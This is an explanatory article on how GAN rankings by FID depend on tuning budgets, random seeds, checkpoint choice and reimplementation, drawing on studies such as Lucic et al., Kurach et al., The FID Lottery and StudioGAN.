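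The Inception Score of 68.25 that Hashim and colleagues report for IGAN is also doubtful. The score roughly counts the classes that a generator produces recognisably, so a perfect generator of 20 equally common classes would score 20. Under the standard formula, a score of 68.25 requires the Inception network to spread its labels over at least 69 classes, but the training data contained only 20. Either the network assigned many of the images to classes absent from the training data, or the score was not calculated in the usual way. In both cases, the higher score does not show that IGAN makes better images than BigGAN, which has an Inception Score of 38.05 in the same table.

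## Do rankings hold when every method gets the same tuning budget?

Rankings often change when every method gets the same tuning budget. When researchers at Google gave seven kinds of GAN the same number of tuning attempts, the order changed from one dataset to the next. For one of the seven, tuning lowered FID by more than the gap between the best and the worst method. Some differences remained under equal budgets. On images of faces, the best method still had less than half the FID of the worst.

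A hyperparameter is a setting that researchers fix before training, such as the learning rate. The tuning budget is the number of combinations of these settings they try for a method before they report its best result. Researchers who invent a new GAN have a strong incentive to tune it well but little incentive to tune competing methods, whose scores they often copy. A lower FID for the new method can therefore come from a better idea or from trying more combinations.

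### Seven losses on one network

Lucic and colleagues tried to compare losses, the formulas that the generator and discriminator minimise, with everything else equal. They trained both networks from an earlier model, InfoGAN, with seven losses on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA. One loss, BEGAN, needs an autoencoder as its discriminator, so they built one of about the same size. They also included a variational autoencoder (VAE), an older kind of generative model that learns by compressing and reconstructing images.

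For each method and dataset, they drew 100 hyperparameter settings at random. They sampled the learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.01 on a logarithmic scale. The discriminator took either one or five steps per generator step, with or without batch normalisation, which rescales the activations within each batch. They also randomly drew any extra hyperparameters a method had. Training lasted 20 epochs on the two small greyscale datasets, 40 on CelebA and 100 on CIFAR-10. Every five epochs they computed FID between 10,000 generated images and 10,000 test images, and they kept each run's lowest value.

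They then retrained the best of the 100 settings 50 times from different random starting weights and reported the mean FID, excluding outliers. Repeating the whole study would take about 6.85 years on a single GPU of the type they used.

| Method | What is distinctive about it | FID on CIFAR-10 | FID on CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax GAN | The original 2014 objective | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 65.6 ± 4.2 |
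| Non-saturating (NS) GAN | The generator maximises log D(G(z)) | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| LSGAN | Squared errors replace the logarithms | 87.1 ± 47.5 | 53.9 ± 2.8 |
| WGAN | The discriminator outputs any number, and clipping limits its weights | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| WGAN-GP | As WGAN, but with a gradient penalty instead of clipping | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |
| DRAGAN | NS GAN with a gradient penalty near real images | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 42.3 ± 3.0 |
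| BEGAN | The discriminator is an autoencoder | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 38.9 ± 0.9 |
| VAE | Not a GAN | 155.7 ± 11.6 | 85.7 ± 3.8 |

The number after each ± is the standard deviation across the retrained runs. LSGAN's is very large on CIFAR-10, which suggests that some of its runs failed badly.

These scores should be compared only with one another. WGAN-GP has an FID of 55.8 on CIFAR-10 here, while Heusel and colleagues measured 24.8 with a different set-up. Lucic's group warn that their numbers are not the state of the art and that larger networks could improve every method.

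Compared with its recommended settings, the search lowered WGAN's score from 154.5 to 55.2 on CIFAR-10 and from 97.9 to 41.3 on CelebA. The CIFAR-10 improvement of about 99 points is much larger than the 32-point gap between the best and worst GANs in that column. Any of the other six losses, once tuned, could have beaten WGAN run on this network with its recommended settings.

### The best of k trials

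If more attempts produce better scores, a method's best FID means little unless we know how many attempts were made. Lucic and colleagues therefore proposed reporting the distribution of the best FID a method reaches in k trials, for every k up to 100.

Let F(y) be the probability that one random setting gives an FID of y or lower. The best of k trials is worse than y only if all k of them are, so

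$$P(\text{best of } k > y) = (1 - F(y))^k$$

Suppose a method's FIDs are spread evenly between a and b. Then 1 − F(y) is (b − y)/(b − a), and the expected best of k trials is

$$a + \int_a^b \left(\frac{b-y}{b-a}\right)^k dy = a + \frac{b-a}{k+1}$$

In an invented example, method A's FIDs are spread evenly between 30 and 90, and those of a worse method B between 35 and 95. The expected best FID for A after 5 trials is 30 + 60/6 = 40, and for B after 19 trials it is 35 + 60/20 = 38. A paper that gave A 5 trials and B 19 would probably report that B is better, although A's expected best is five points better at any equal budget.

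Extra trials can help B only so much, since none of its settings scores below 35. With 11 trials, A's expected best score is already 35, and from then on no budget would bring B's expected best below A's. Extra trials for the worse method can hide a real difference when the better method has had few trials, but not when both have had many.

Equal budgets don't always produce a single ranking either. Suppose method C is easy to tune but limited, with FIDs between 38 and 48. With 5 trials each, C's expected best FID is 39.7 and A's is 40, so C wins. With 6 trials each, C's is 39.4 and A's is 38.6, so A wins. Both comparisons are fair, so which method is better depends on how many settings the user can try.

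The ranking of real models can also change with the number of tuning trials. The best-known proposal for reporting this in language processing, *Show Your Work* (2019), recommends giving the expected best score for each number of trials. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) plots such curves for two networks that sort documents by topic. The more complex network was harder to tune and overtook the simpler one only after a number of trials.

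### How reliable are the budget curves?

Measuring the best of k directly would mean repeating the whole search many times, so Lucic and colleagues used the bootstrap, which reuses existing runs. To estimate the best of 10 trials, for example, they drew 10 FIDs at random from the 100 they had, allowing repeats, and recorded the lowest. They did this 5,000 times and plotted the mean of these lowest scores with an interval of one standard deviation.

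Resampling the 100 FIDs with repeats estimates the best of k trials well for small k and badly for large k. A draw of 100 misses the best run with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the estimate for 100 trials is worse than the best FID from the 100 real trials. A draw also can't contain an FID lower than the lowest of the 100, so the method can't show what a luckier search would have found.

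Tang and colleagues proved that, on average, this kind of estimate makes methods look worse than they are. In one of their simulations, the error was large enough to reverse the order of two models. The intervals were also too narrow. With 50 runs, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time by k = 20. Tang and colleagues note that the intervals in the GAN study have the same problem.

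An unbiased alternative averages the best result over every possible group of k different runs. But it varies more from sample to sample, and *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) reports that using it led to the wrong winner more often than using the biased estimates did.

In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) found a way to draw a band that contains the entire true curve with a stated probability. Their rule of thumb is that bounding the curve over the first *k* trials with 80% confidence takes about 6.25 × *k* runs. The rule comes from experiments with a language model, but the method makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. If the rule also holds for FID, 100 runs per method are enough to bound the curve over roughly the first 16 trials.

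The study's main conclusion is that differences between GANs become less relevant as the budget grows, but the resampled curves are least reliable at large budgets.

### Did most methods reach similar scores?

Lucic and colleagues conclude that most models can reach similar scores with enough tuning and random restarts, but their table only partly supports this. On CIFAR-10, WGAN, WGAN-GP and NS GAN score within 3.3 points of one another, but the other four GANs are between 11 and 29 points behind NS GAN. The conclusion hardly fits the CelebA results, where WGAN-GP scored 30.0, NS GAN 55.0 and the minimax GAN 65.6.

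A narrower claim in the same paper is that no method consistently beat NS GAN. WGAN is nearly a counterexample, because its mean FID is lower on all four datasets (6.7 against 6.8 on MNIST, 21.5 against 26.5 on Fashion-MNIST, and the other two as shown in the table). The MNIST gap is negligible. The other gaps are too large to be explained by variation between retraining runs of the chosen settings, but the search for those settings was also random. Another 100 random draws might have found a better setting for either method, and the ± figures don't include that uncertainty.

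The study makes a stronger case that the winner depends on the dataset. WGAN-GP was far ahead on CelebA, but its FID of 20.3 on MNIST was the worst of the seven GANs. Even with proper tuning, a researcher who tested it only on faces would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who tested it only on digits.

The ranking also depended on the metric. In a side experiment, Lucic's group trained the models on simple pictures of triangles. A program can measure how far each generated picture is from a true triangle, so the group could estimate precision and recall directly. NS GAN and WGAN did well on both, while BEGAN, which ranked second on CelebA by FID, did poorly.

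The study used one modest architecture and small images, and it acknowledges that harder data and bigger networks might produce larger differences between methods. It could not rule out that some GANs are much better under conditions it didn't test.

The conference where the paper appeared, NIPS (2018), published the reviewers' reports. One reviewer called the conclusions too strong, because similar averages across datasets don't mean that every GAN reaches the same best score on each one. Another suggested the more modest claim that the choice of loss makes no significant difference on a fixed architecture. This reviewer also pointed out that WGAN or WGAN-GP had the lowest FID on every dataset, which the paper had not discussed. A third found the main conclusion unsurprising and of little help to practitioners. The reviewers also worried that few laboratories could afford to repeat the work,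 although the code had been released.

The most serious objection is that the random search didn't start from each method's recommended settings. A reviewer asked what would have happened if it had, because the WGAN-GP paper had reported that one set of values worked in many experiments. Lucic's group had a partial answer, which was that recommended settings, such as WGAN's, often did badly on their network. But the study didn't try searching near those settings, which is different from using them unchanged.

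The width of the search also affects some methods more than others. After the search on Fashion-MNIST, Lucic and colleagues identified narrower ranges that had worked well. Leaving aside two hyperparameters that made little difference, NS GAN needed only a learning rate in the middle third of the original range, so about 33 of its 100 random settings fell within the narrower ranges. WGAN-GP needed the same learning-rate range, no batch normalisation (half of all settings) and a penalty strength in the lower two thirds of its range. Only about 11 of its 100 settings met all three conditions (1/3 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/9). With the same budget of 100 trials, NS GAN therefore had three times as many settings in the ranges that worked well.

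Lucic's group consider this fair, because practitioners must search the extra hyperparameters too. That is reasonable for someone starting from nothing, but less so for someone who has read the WGAN-GP paper. Lourie and colleagues make the general point that any comparison of tuning effort depends on the search space, since a method with a small enough space will always look easy to tune.

When Lucic's group drew 50 settings from the narrow ranges for each dataset, NS GAN's ranges carried over well from Fashion-MNIST to the other datasets, while WGAN was more sensitive. For someone with a new dataset and little computing power, that difference could matter more than a few points of FID.

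### Normalisation and penalties

A second study by much of the same team, *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2019), addressed several of these criticisms. It used deeper networks, added images of bedrooms and faces at 128 pixels, and varied the loss independently of the techniques that stabilise the discriminator. WGAN-GP, for example, combines a loss with a gradient penalty, so its lead on CelebA could have come from either. The new study could combine the penalty with any loss.

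The two most important techniques both keep the discriminator's output from changing too sharply when an image changes slightly. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. The gradient penalty adds a term to the discriminator's loss that grows as the slope of the discriminator's output moves away from 1. The penalty's strength is another hyperparameter to tune, and computing the slope slows each training step.

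The search began with 24 combinations of values that had worked in earlier papers. It then added 240 settings chosen by Bayesian optimisation, which selects new settings based on the results so far. Kurach's group trained each of the 24 settings from earlier papers five times and used the median FID.

Kurach's group compared methods in two ways. The first was the FID distribution of the best 5% of models, where a low median means good images and a narrow spread means stable training. This measure ignores the other 95%, so a method that usually fails can still do well on it. The second measure, the best FID for a given budget, corrects for that. The group simulated a practitioner who first tries settings from the literature and then explores new ones, and averaged the best result over 1,000 simulated searches.

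The table gives the best median FIDs among the literature settings for the smaller of their two main architectures, with the non-saturating loss.

| Stabilising device | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ faces | LSUN bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.75 | 66.42 | 180.36 |
| Spectral normalisation | 26.66 | 31.14 | 63.46 |
| Gradient penalty | Not listed | 31.13 | 66.58 |
| Both | 26.23 | Not listed | Not listed |

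The gaps arise because Kurach and colleagues list only the top two settings in each category. Spectral normalisation lowered FID by about 3 points on CIFAR-10, 35 on faces and 117 on bedrooms. This supports the earlier warning that differences might grow on harder data. If the team had tested only CIFAR-10, they might have concluded that spectral normalisation hardly matters.

Spectral normalisation and the gradient penalty were nearly equal on faces and bedrooms at their best settings, but they differed more clearly in how much tuning they needed. In one comparison, a user had to try at least six settings with the gradient penalty to get an FID below 100, while spectral normalisation reached a lower FID with two. The gradient penalty helped in some cases but did not make training stable, and batch normalisation in the discriminator made results worse.

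Changing the loss mattered less. Kurach's group tried the non-saturating, least-squares and Wasserstein losses and found that spectral normalisation improved results on both of the larger datasets. They judged the non-saturating loss stable enough to recommend as the default, with spectral normalisation. For users with more computing power, they suggested adding the gradient penalty and training until the model stops improving.

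In light of that advice, WGAN-GP's lead on CelebA in the first study may come more from its penalty than from its Wasserstein loss. Adding a similar penalty to NS GAN, as DRAGAN does, also improved the score, from 55.0 to 42.3. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two penalties apply at different points and WGAN scored 41.3 without a penalty.

Even this search favoured methods that learn quickly, because it gave every method the same number of short trials. All models on faces and bedrooms stopped training after 100,000 discriminator steps. Models with the gradient penalty did better when the discriminator took five steps for each generator step, which left only 20,000 generator steps. In a separate test, Kurach's group found that another 100,000 steps would probably have improved these models.

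### Why nobody tunes modern GANs this way

Kurach's group left BigGAN and StyleGAN to future work, and large equal-budget searches have remained rare. The obvious reason is the compute they require. In the 2018 search by Lucic and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 run used 5 million training images, so trying 100 settings for one method took about 500 million. The hyperparameter table that Huang and colleagues published for R3GAN lists 250 million images for a single CIFAR-10 run, half as many as that entire search. For ImageNet at 64 pixels, it lists 1 billion images on 64 GPUs.

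Modern GANs still need tuning. R3GAN's gradient penalties start at a strength of 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 150 on FFHQ at 256 pixels, a 3,000-fold difference. The table lists the configuration chosen for each dataset but not how many were tried, so readers can't tell how much of R3GAN's lead over older models comes from tuning.

The closest later equivalent to that search is in medical imaging. In *GANs for Medical Image Synthesis*, Skandarani, Jodoin and Lalande (2021) used about 500 GPU-days, a fifth of the earlier study's computing time, to train GANs ranging from the simple DCGAN to StyleGAN on heart, liver and retina scans. They concluded that GANs are "far from being equal". This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2018 result, because Lucic's group kept the architecture fixed, while Skandarani and colleagues used StyleGAN with its own architecture. The medical study also kept only the runs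 with the best FID, so it can't show how the ranking changes with the tuning budget.

Other researchers have matched model size and training data rather than tuning budget. *Does Diffusion Beat GAN in Image Super Resolution?* (2024) did this for GANs and diffusion models that sharpen low-resolution pictures, and the GANs reached the quality of modern diffusion models. This rules out scale as the explanation for a difference, but it doesn't show how many settings had to be tried for each method.

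A design that needs less compute exists for generators of tabular data, meaning rows and columns rather than images. *Tabular Data Generation Models* (2024) starts with a large hyperparameter search for each model, including a GAN called CTGAN. It then keeps only the values that the search selected most often and compares the models again, giving each the same small tuning budget. Image researchers could do something similar with small versions of their models, if good settings for a small model also suit a large one.

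### Equal training is not equal tuning

Many papers now offer a different kind of fairness: they train the new method and its rival with the same settings for the same length of time. Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination*, do this carefully for a method called BOLT-GAN. WGAN-GP trains its discriminator to widen the gap between its average outputs for real and generated images. BOLT-GAN does the same after squeezing each output f(x) into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function σ. With equal numbers of real and generated images, its discriminator maximises

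$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\sigma(f(x))\right] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}\left[\sigma(f(G(z)))\right]$$

minus a gradient penalty on f. The two methods shared their architecture, learning rate, batch size and penalty coefficient, and both trained for 20 epochs. A third model, hinge GAN, used spectral normalisation instead of the penalty, so it is a looser comparison.

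| Dataset | WGAN-GP | Hinge GAN | BOLT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60.0 | 46.9 | 44.2 |
| LSUN churches | 43.5 | 19.7 | 14.8 |
| LSUN bedrooms | 102.5 | 28.8 | 28.4 |
| CelebA | 10.3 | 19.6 | 9.2 |

BOLT-GAN has the lowest FID on every dataset after 20 epochs with these particular settings. A different method could do best in a matched search, where each method gets k attempts to find good settings.

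WGAN-GP, for example, got an FID of 102.5 on bedrooms under the shared settings, while Heusel and colleagues got 9.5 for it. The two studies used different networks, training lengths and numbers of images, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a gap that large suggests that WGAN-GP can do much better than it did here.

Tavasoli Naeini's group did vary one hyperparameter, trying penalty coefficients of 1, 5, 10 and 20 for both methods on CIFAR-10. WGAN-GP's FID stayed between 59.6 and 61.1, and BOLT-GAN's between 43.6 and 46.7. This check was useful because the sigmoid shrinks the other part of the loss, so the same coefficient amounts to a stronger penalty in BOLT-GAN. Since FID changed little, penalty strength is unlikely to explain the gap between the methods. But the group tried only four values of one hyperparameter, far fewer than 100 random settings, and kept the learning rate,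 often the most important choice, fixed.

Training length also affects the gaps between methods. On CIFAR-10, BOLT-GAN led hinge GAN by 2.7 points after 20 epochs. After 100 epochs the scores were 34.9 and 35.8, a gap of 0.9, which is about how much BOLT-GAN's score varies between seeds. Most of its early lead came from learning faster. WGAN-GP's score got worse with more training, reaching 68.5 after 100 epochs. Its recall fell from 0.183 to 0.102, so it was also covering less of the data. A search that kept each run's best checkpoint, as the 2018 study did, would have discarded WGAN-GP's later result.

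The clearest case is a version of the experiment with class labels. After 50 epochs, BOLT-GAN had an FID of 44.6 and hinge GAN 63.2, while WGAN-GP became unstable and ended above 300. Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues rightly describe this as instability under the settings they used. In a random search, that run would be one failed trial out of many, and another setting might have worked.

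## Does the same recipe give the same score when it is trained again?

The same recipe gives only roughly the same score when it is trained again. When a team retrains its own model and changes only the random seed, FID usually moves by a few percent. When another team repeats the recipe, the change can be far larger. In one set of reruns, BigGAN's FID on CIFAR-10 was 4.16 instead of the published 14.73, and SAGAN's on ImageNet was 51.82 instead of 18.28. A change of a few percent can swap two models that are adjacent in a table, and the larger changes can reverse the order of models that looked far apart.

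### Changing only the seed

A training run uses random numbers to set the network's starting weights, shuffle the training images and, in many methods, add noise at every step. Scoring also uses random numbers, because the generator turns random inputs into the images used to compute FID. A team can therefore repeat the training with a new training seed, or keep the trained model and generate new images with a new sampling seed.

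In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained 25 SiT-B/2 models on ImageNet at 256 pixels, using the same recipe but a different seed for each. They then generated ten sets of 50,000 images from each model, which gave 250 FIDs. SiT is a flow model, not a GAN, so the results apply to GANs only by analogy.

The mean FID was 34.74, which is high because the model is small and ran without guidance. The best of the 250 scores was 33.59 and the worst was 35.69. The average scores of the 25 models had a standard deviation of 0.438, or about 1.3% of the mean. The ten scores of a single model had a standard deviation of 0.137, or 0.4%, so FID varied 3.2 times as much with retraining as with resampling.

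Papers that give an error bar for FID often compute it from several sampling seeds on one trained model. That error bar leaves out the variation between training runs, which is larger. Generating ten times as many sets of images would shrink the error bar, but it would not show what FID a second training run would get.

Dufour and colleagues then varied one source of chance at a time and fixed the others.

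| What varied between training runs | Standard deviation of FID | Share of the full spread |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.438 | 100% |
| Noise added at each training step | 0.336 | 77% |
| Starting weights | 0.294 | 67% |
| Order of the training images | 0.221 | 51% |
| Nothing except rounding on the GPUs | 0.047 | 11% |

The shares overlap, so they don't add up to 100%. If the sources were independent, their standard deviations would combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. For the three middle rows, that would give 0.50, more than the 0.438 the team observed. Fixing one source therefore removes less of the variation than you would expect from its row.

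The last row comes from 24 runs with identical seeds. GPUs add numbers in a slightly different order each time, which changes the rounding. These small differences grew during training until the runs' final weights differed by 5–6%, but their FID scores hardly differed.

A team cannot rely on reusing starting weights that scored well once, because their ranking changes with the rest of the run. Dufour's group paired ten sets of starting weights with 15 combinations of image order and training noise. The set with the best average came first in only five of the 15 combinations, and most sets finished in the top three at least once and in the bottom three at least once.

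Larger models and longer training didn't remove the variation either. Across four model sizes and checkpoints up to 2 million steps, the spread between training seeds was between 0.74% and 2.06% of the mean FID, with a median of 1.30%. In the largest model, the unluckiest seed needed 2 million steps to reach the FID that the luckiest reached in 1 million. In the two smallest models, the luckiest seed was 1.25 times as fast. A training speed-up of that size, measured from one run per method, may be due to the seeds alone.

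When the team tuned the guidance strength separately for each pair of seeds, the mean FID fell to 7.42 and the spread between training seeds fell to 0.67%. But the order of the 25 models also changed, and eight moved at least five places, so the model that scores best without guidance may not be the best with it.

### How much do GANs vary?

Nobody appears to have run the same experiment on a modern GAN, but two older papers allow a rough comparison. In their tuning study, Lucic and colleagues retrained each method's chosen setting 50 times. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, trained several versions of BigGAN from eight random starts each. Dividing each reported spread by its mean gives percentages to compare with those for SiT.

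| Model | Dataset | Runs | FID | Spread as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 1.6% |
| NS GAN | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 3.2% |
| WGAN | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 4.2% |
| NS GAN | CelebA | 50 | 55.0 ± 3.3 | 6.0% |
| BigGAN, narrow version | ImageNet, 128 pixels | 8 | 10.48 ± 0.10 | 1.0% |
| BigGAN, full version | ImageNet, 128 pixels | 8 | 8.51 ± 0.32 | 3.8% |
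| BigGAN, before three late changes | ImageNet, 128 pixels | 8 | 9.54 ± 0.62 | 6.5% |
| SiT-B/2 (flow model) | ImageNet, 256 pixels | 25 | 34.74 ± 0.44 | 1.3% |

Scores for most of the GANs vary more than SiT's. The figures from Lucic's group also understate the variation, because they leave out outliers, which were usually runs that had collapsed or failed to train. Some combinations varied much more than the table suggests. The spread was 25% of the mean score for WGAN-GP on MNIST and 55% for LSGAN on CIFAR-10.

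These GANs are old, and most of their FIDs are far above those of current models, so their percentages may not apply to newer GANs. In *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks*, Nowinowski and Krawiec (2026) trained a newer GAN on faces twice with the same settings and got FIDs of 3.15 and 3.21. That gap is what one would expect from a spread of about 1.3%, but a single pair of runs is weak evidence.

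Variation between training runs can also make it hard to judge individual design choices. Adding one regularisation technique moved BigGAN's mean FID from 8.73 ± 0.45 to 8.51 ± 0.32. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the uncertainty in the difference between two averages of eight runs is about 0.20, only slightly less than the improvement of 0.22. FID alone would have given little reason to adopt the technique, but it was also meant to make models tolerate truncation, and 60% of models did so with it, compared with 16% without it.

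### When two scores are too close to rank

Suppose that model A has an FID of 2.10 and model B an FID of 2.05, each from one training run. If the spread between seeds is 1.3%, the standard deviation of each score is about 0.013 × 2.075 = 0.027. The difference between two independent scores varies more than either of them, by a factor of √2, so its standard deviation is about 0.038. The gap between A and B is then

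$$\frac{2.10 - 2.05}{0.038} \approx 1.3 \text{ standard deviations}$$

Two equally good recipes would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in five, so the two runs don't show which model is better.

Averaging over more runs makes a comparison more reliable. With n runs per model, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages is σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of a single score. With three runs each, a gap of 0.05 would be 2.3 standard deviations, which most researchers would accept as evidence. But if the spread is 4%, as it was for WGAN on CIFAR-10, the same confidence requires more than 20 runs of each model.

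The result depends heavily on the assumed spread. With the smaller spread that Dufour's group found under tuned guidance, the gap between A and B would exceed two standard deviations after one run each. However, the group measured that spread at scores around 7.4 and didn't test models with an FID near 2.

The same calculation applies to scores in the tables above. On ImageNet, the one-step model Drifting scored 1.54 and the GAN CAT scored 1.56. At a spread of 1.3%, that gap is 0.7 standard deviations. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL leads R3GAN, with a score of 1.85 against 1.96. That gap is about three standard deviations if GANs vary as little as SiT, but only one if their spread is 4%.

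*The FID Lottery* gives three different thresholds below which a gap between scores is inconclusive: about 1.3% in its abstract, 2% in its advice to practitioners and 3–4% in its discussion of model size. The 3–4% threshold is the most suitable for comparing two single runs. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.3%, two standard deviations of the difference come to 2 × √2 × 1.3%, or about 3.7%. This threshold covers only variation from the random seed, not differences in tuning or scoring code.

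### Picking the best checkpoint

Teams that report the lowest FID among many saved checkpoints get a score that is slightly too good. Part of the chosen checkpoint's lead usually comes from a lucky sample of images, and that part disappears when someone generates new ones.

To estimate this error in a simple case, suppose that 20 checkpoints are equally good and their measured scores follow a bell curve. The lowest score is then, on average, 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. With the 0.4% sampling error that Dufour's group measured, the reported FID would be about 0.75% too low. A team can remove this modest bias by scoring the chosen checkpoint again on fresh images.

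The same arithmetic gives a bigger effect when a team trains several times and reports the best run. The best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, which is 1.5% when the standard deviation is 1.3% of the mean and 4.7% when it is 4%. Scoring the best model again on fresh images does not correct this, because that model really is better than those from the other runs. Only the average over runs shows what the recipe usually delivers. Lucic's group, who reported means over retrained runs, warned that reporting the best FID "opens the door for random seed optimization".

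The quality of a GAN often swings during training. In *EmbeddGAN*, Caldwell, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the FID of four GANs over 500 epochs. On CelebA, DCGAN's FID varied by up to 15 points between consecutive checkpoints. Each measurement used only 5,000 images, which adds noise, but the swings are too large to be mainly sampling error. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest FID finds a network that really is better than those at neighbouring checkpoints. It also favours erratic methods, because a score that swings widely has a lower minimum than a steady one with the same average.

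The choice of checkpoint can also decide a ranking. EmbeddGAN, the new method in that paper, had an FID of 29.29 on CelebA after 300 epochs and 32.09 after 500. Caldwell's group reported every method's score after 500 epochs, which put EmbeddGAN behind WGAN-GP at 30.67. If they had used EmbeddGAN's score after 300 epochs and kept WGAN-GP's the same, EmbeddGAN would have ranked ahead.

A fixed stopping point isn't always possible. The full version of BigGAN collapsed after about 165,000 training steps on average, but the exact step varied between runs. Brock and colleagues had to stop training early, and for some of their smaller experiments they report scores from checkpoints saved just before the collapse. Anyone repeating such a recipe needs the rule for choosing the checkpoint as well as the settings, because a run stopped at the published step count may already have collapsed.

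### Retraining GANs in one shared library

The figures so far come from teams that repeated their own work. In *StudioGAN*, Kang, Shin and Park (2022) rebuilt other people's GANs in a software library of about 30 designs, trained them from scratch and compared the results with the scores in the original papers. Their CIFAR-10 benchmark results are averages of three runs, while those for ImageNet and FFHQ come from one run.

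| Dataset | Model | Published FID | Retrained FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WGAN-GP | 40.1 | 36.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | SNDCGAN | 29.3 | 15.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | SNResGAN | 21.7 | 9.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | PD-GAN | 17.5 | 29.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | BigGAN | 14.73 | 4.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | StyleGAN2 | 6.96 | 3.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | StyleGAN2 with ADA | 2.42 | 2.31 |
| ImageNet, 128 pixels | SNGAN | 27.62 | 28.39 |
| ImageNet, 128 pixels | SAGAN | 18.28 | 51.82 |
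| ImageNet, 128 pixels | BigGAN | 8.7 | 8.35 |
| FFHQ, 1,024 pixels | StyleGAN2 | 2.70 | 2.76 |

SNGAN introduced spectral normalisation. Its SNDCGAN version uses a plain network, and its SNResGAN version uses a residual network. PD-GAN gives the discriminator the class label in a new way. SAGAN adds attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence one another.

When retrained, StyleGAN2 on FFHQ and BigGAN on ImageNet scored within about 4% of the published figures, a difference that a change of seed alone could produce. Other scores changed by far more than the seed could plausibly explain.

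The most striking change on CIFAR-10 is in the gap between BigGAN and StyleGAN2. In the published scores, StyleGAN2's FID is 7.77 points lower, less than half of BigGAN's. After retraining in the shared library, it is only 0.47 points lower, which doesn't support the impression from the original papers that the StyleGAN2 design is far better for small photographs.

PD-GAN leads SNResGAN by about four points in the published scores but trails it by about 20 after retraining. This reversal shows only that at least one implementation contains an important detail missing from its description. It does not prove that SNResGAN is the better method, because Kang and colleagues list PD-GAN among the models they failed to reproduce.

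SAGAN is the clearest case of a score that failed to reproduce. Kang's group reproduced SNGAN's published score on ImageNet, but their SAGAN got an FID of 51.82, almost three times the published figure. According to the group, their two implementations differ only in SAGAN's attention layers and learning rate. BigGAN's results suggest that SAGAN's published score is sound. Brock's group started from SAGAN's architecture, changed some training details, doubled the batch size and got an FID of 15.30. Kang's higher score is therefore probably due more to the reimplementation than to SAGAN itself.

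Despite these changes, the overall order on CIFAR-10 stayed fairly similar. Thirteen methods have both a published and a retrained score, and the rank correlation between the two lists is 0.86, where 1 would mean the same order. StyleGAN2 with ADA comes first in both lists and WGAN-GP last. The published scores could separate good methods from bad ones, but they were a poor guide to the size of the gaps between methods and to the order of methods with similar scores.

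Eleven of the 13 methods scored better after retraining than in their own papers. Older published scores are thus often far from the best a method can do, and a new method that beats a score copied from an older paper may owe part of its margin to better training. For example, DiffAug is a technique that alters both real and generated images before the discriminator sees them. Going by published scores, it improves BigGAN from 14.73 to 8.59, about six points. In the main benchmark of Kang's group, which runs both versions in the same pipeline, it improves BigGAN from 4.16 to 3.35, less than one point.

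Tables of published scores can also include retrained ones. The CIFAR-10 comparison by Huang and colleagues, reproduced in the earlier table, lists StyleGAN3-R with ADA at 10.83 and BigGAN at 14.73. The StyleGAN3-R score matches a retrained score in *StudioGAN* to the second decimal, while 14.73 is BigGAN's original score. StyleGAN3-R is ahead in that table, but if both scores came from *StudioGAN*, BigGAN would be ahead, with 4.16 against 10.83.

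### Why the scores changed

Kang and colleagues could not identify most of the causes, which they say is extremely demanding. For StyleGAN2 on CIFAR-10, the cause they name is how the software prepares the training images. For BigGAN, whose CIFAR-10 score a third paper had also reported as 7.27, they suspect different hyperparameters and a different treatment of batch normalisation. Part of that treatment affects only how the finished generator runs. In their own test, that part changed the CIFAR-10 score by about half a point, so it can't explain a drop of more than ten.

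They also report that very small changes, such as the order in which the program loads data onto the GPU, can alter results considerably. In the SiT experiment with identical seeds, however, rounding differences barely affected FID. Both observations may be right, because a GAN's two networks react to each other and can amplify a small disturbance. Kang's group saw runs fail unexpectedly when they used lower-precision arithmetic to save time, and they restarted those that collapsed early. Restarting is reasonable in practice, but their averages, like those of Lucic's group, therefore include only the runs that worked.

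### Rerunning the official code

A team that uses the original software avoids most of these problems. Nowinowski and Krawiec did this for four GANs, changing the official code as little as possible and printing the published scores in brackets beside their own. They needed reliable baselines to show that their own method helps, which trains a generator partly to match a running average of its past versions.

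| Dataset | Model | Published FID | Rerun FID | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ, 256 pixels | StyleGAN2-ADA | 4.30 | 4.00 | −7% |
| FFHQ, 256 pixels | ProjectedGAN | 3.39 | 3.90 | +15% |
| FFHQ, 256 pixels | StyleNAT | 2.05 | 2.17 | +6% |
| LSUN churches, 256 pixels | ProjectedGAN | 1.59 | 2.11 | +33% |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | StyleGAN-XL | 1.51 | 2.24 | +48% |

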